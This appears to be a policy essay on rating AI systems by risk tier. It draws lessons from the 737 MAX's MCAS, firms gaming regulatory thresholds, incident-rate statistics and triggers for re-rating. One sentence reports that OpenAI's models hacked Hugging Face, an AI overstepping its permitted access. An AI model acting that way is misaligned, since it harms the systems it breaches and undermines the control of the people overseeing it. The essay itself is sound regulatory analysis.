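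The Lion Air crash came after a warning. On the previous flight, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, and a different crew cut power to the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. Their response shows that Boeing's assumption about pilots wasn't absurd, but a rating has to hold for more than one crew. That crew's captain reported unreliable speed readings but didn't mention the shaking control column or that they had cut the power. The airline's safety office acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the crash.

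The FAA responded to the first crash by requiring new instructions for pilots. In December 2018 it estimated, in an internal analysis that a House committee later released, that the fleet would likely have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

Boeing then changed MCAS so that both sensors must agree before it activates, a false reading can trigger it only once, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes match three safety issues that the FAA (2022) lists separately: reliance on a single sensor, repeated commands and the software's authority. Boeing also revised the pilots' training, but the software changes matter more because they limit what MCAS can do even if a crew responds slowly.

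### Products just below a line

Companies do redesign products to qualify for easier rules. Japan used to set fuel-economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found in a 2018 study that about 10% of cars had become heavier in response, by 110 kg on average. That much extra weight gives an 1,800 kg car 6% more energy in a crash at the same speed, which makes it more dangerous to others.

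Company size shows the same pattern. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that the number of firms drops sharply at that point. Later research using payroll records found a smaller drop, which suggests some firms had under-reported their staff. A regulator who sees a cluster should therefore check the measurements before concluding that companies have changed what they do.

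California's 10,001-pound threshold for autonomous trucks could encourage similar behaviour. Other US rules for commercial vehicles already begin at that weight, and manufacturers have sold heavy pickups with an option that lowers the official weight rating to 10,000 pounds without making the truck lighter. A regulator could count vehicles in narrow weight bands before and after a rule takes effect, then inspect those just under the threshold.

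A cluster of systems just below a tier's limit isn't always a sign of evasion. Suppose Tier 1 covers systems that could lose up to $100,000, and many operators set a spending cap of $99,000. If the bank enforces the cap, the rule has worked, because those systems can now do less harm. But an operator who runs ten agents on the same model, each with its own cap, could lose $990,000 to one flaw. The regulator should add together the caps of agents that share an owner and a model.

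### The lowest tier

Most systems will be in the lowest tier, which regulators have the least reason to inspect. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) surveyed officials to study how environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland dealt with low-risk sites such as dry cleaners and septic tanks. They found that the agencies mostly used the same methods as at high-risk sites, only less often or less intensively. Exceptions included Ireland's heavy reliance on operators to assess themselves.

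Officials said their agencies were generally good at noticing changes in risk, but many added that noticing them was difficult and often happened only after a complaint. Field staff were more satisfied with the system than senior staff were. These are officials' opinions, so they are weak evidence of how well the sites were controlled.

Black and Baldwin separate sites that can't do much harm from those that are low-risk only because somebody manages them well. They also ask whether the risk could change or accumulate. One farm that washes a little waste into a river does almost no damage, but thousands of farms doing the same can pollute it. A regulator who rates each farm separately may miss the problem.

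Research cited by Black and Baldwin gives little reason to inspect every site frequently. Inspections had little effect on compliance, and longer gaps between them made little or no difference. *When risk-based regulation aims low*, their follow-up article with the same main title, instead offers a grid for choosing how closely to regulate a site, based on the type of risk and the type of operator. British regulators have used the framework for small sewage discharges, petrol stations and dry cleaners, according to LSE's *Making waste treatment safer business*.

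A regulator could learn a lot from a small random sample of AI systems. Suppose 10,000 systems are in the lowest tier and 2% of them belong higher. If inspectors check 200 at random, the chance that they find no mistakes is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 150 of the 10,000 have the wrong rating. Inspectors could check most of these systems remotely by comparing their current permissions with those on file.

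### Counts and rates

Incident counts are a poor basis for moving systems between tiers unless officials also know how much people use each system. The fleets below are invented. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each fleet's crash rate.

| Fleet | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 300 | 150 million | 2 | 1.8–2.2 |
| Established truck company | 12 | 2 million | 6 | 3.1–10.5 |
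| New truck company | 3 | 500,000 | 6 | 1.2–17.5 |

The robotaxis had 25 times as many crashes as the established truck company but a third of its crash rate. The new truck company had the same measured rate as the established one, but its three crashes are too few to show that it is worse than the robotaxis. Officials would also need to compare crash rates on similar roads, since city streets have more minor collisions than freeways.

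The 737 MAX shows why this matters. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, two crashes would be normal over 5 to 6 million flights, but the MAX had two in well under a million before the FAA grounded it.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot A has 10 million users who each hold 100 conversations a year, and chatbot B has 1 million users who each hold 1,000. Both handle a billion conversations. If A has 500 harmful incidents and B has 200, A is worse per conversation. But B has 200 incidents per million users and A has only 50, so the average user of B faces four times the risk. An engineer comparing the models needs the rate per conversation, while a regulator worried about heavy users needs the rate per user.

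### What AI incident reports can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, is much more useful for finding new kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024, according to OpenAI. The comparison is rough because many incidents involved other systems, but with use growing so quickly, the rise in incidents doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use.

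The press also covers some platforms more than others. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist makes the news, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that software was involved, so neither a journalist nor a regulator hears about it. If officials assigned tiers by counting press reports, they would tend to overrate the danger of visible machines and underrate the danger of decisions made in private.

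Mandatory reports fix part of this problem. US companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA since 2021, but the published reports don't include the miles each fleet drove. In June 2025 NHTSA also narrowed the reporting rules for driver-assistance systems, so a later fall in the count wouldn't be evidence that cars were safer. Waymo has its own mileage, and in a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. A regulator with mileage from every company could check such results and make the comparison itself.

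Medical reports have a different weakness, in that a product with more reports isn't necessarily more dangerous. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports to the FDA about AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. Those products may be unusually dangerous, or their faults may be easier for users to notice and report.

A careful company can look worse than a careless one because it detects and reports a larger share of its failures. A company that has 100 failures and detects 90% of them reports 90, while one that has 200 and detects 30% reports only 60. Legal definitions also keep some incidents out of reports. For example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but the incident didn't meet California's reporting threshold.

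Mandatory reports can show where failures begin, as the first annual DORA report did for outside suppliers in EU finance. AI incident reports would be similarly useful if each listed the platform, the model version and the permissions in use. Public AI incident data currently can't establish whether serious harm is more closely tied to the platform than to the model's capability.

Since one report can prove that a harm is possible, it can be enough to reopen a rating. A lack of reports shouldn't lower a rating, because it may only mean that nobody was looking.

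### What to record

Each operator should keep a file with the system's rating, the assumptions behind it, and the version of the rating method. The version matters because officials may otherwise rate identical hazards differently. According to the US Department of Energy, a safety board asked it to require a single version of its hazard standard for nuclear facilities, after several had been in use. The operator should also record use and harm in units that suit the platform:

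| Platform | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miles, by type of road | Crashes by severity, hard braking |
| Grid control room | Hours of operation, commands sent | Person-hours without power |
| Hiring or benefits office | Decisions, by group of applicants | Decisions reversed after review |
| Public chatbot | Users and conversations | Confirmed injuries and crimes |
| Agent with accounts | Tasks completed, permissions used | Losses, actions outside the task |

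### What forces a new rating

A yearly review is too slow for software that can gain a permission overnight. The operator should also have to rate a system again when:

- it can reach a new account, machine or group of people
- its speed, spending limit or physical authority rises by more than a set amount
- its provider replaces the model or changes it substantially
- it causes serious harm, or a person prevents such harm at the last moment
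- the same model fails seriously on another platform

Officials should measure each increase from the last full rating. Otherwise an operator allowed to raise a limit by up to 20% without a review could do so five times in a row and reach about 2.5 times the original limit. The old limit should also stay in force until the new rating is finished. Under that rule, MCAS would have kept its 0.6-degree limit until Boeing had properly tested the larger one.

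After a serious incident, the regulator may need to act before it knows the cause, for example by restricting a fleet, as California can. The review should then go to someone outside the company. Under a US chemical-safety rule from 2024, an accident means that a third party must carry out the site's next required audit, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Finalizes Major Changes to RMP Rule*. The auditor can't take a job with the site's owner for at least two years afterwards. (The EPA has since said that it will reconsider the rule.)

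### Who may challenge a rating

Operators will challenge ratings that seem too high, but they have little reason to challenge low ones. Workers, customers and people living near a platform should therefore be able to ask for a review too. *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) argues that deciding which risks come first always involves political choices, so experts shouldn't be the only people who can question the result. To keep the number of challenges manageable, the regulator could require each one to identify a missing fact or a wrong assumption in a public summary of the file.

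A company's own engineers often know the most about a faulty rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees who checked the aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and recommended that they be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. Staff who rate AI systems need the same protection.

### When a system may move down

A good safety record can justify lighter duties within a tier, such as fewer inspections. But a system should move to a lower tier only if it has become able to do less harm, for instance because the operator has removed its access to a switch. An inspector can confirm such a change quickly, so the operator needn't wait years for statistics.

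US air-pollution law shows the risk of making it too hard or too easy to leave a strict tier. A factory counts as a major source if it could emit 10 tons or more of one hazardous pollutant a year. A 1995 policy, which ALL4 (2024) describes as "once in, always in", kept major sources under the strict rules even after they cut their emissions below that threshold. This stopped factories from relaxing their controls, but it also gave them less reason to make further cuts. The EPA dropped the policy in 2018. Without it, a factory whose strict controls had reduced its emissions to 1 ton could leave the tier and let its emissions rise to 9.9 tons.

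An AI regulator can avoid both problems by making the lower tier conditional on the change that justified it. If a freight company removes its assistant's power to edit delivery addresses, the assistant could move to the lower tier at once, but the company would have to get a new rating before restoring that power.
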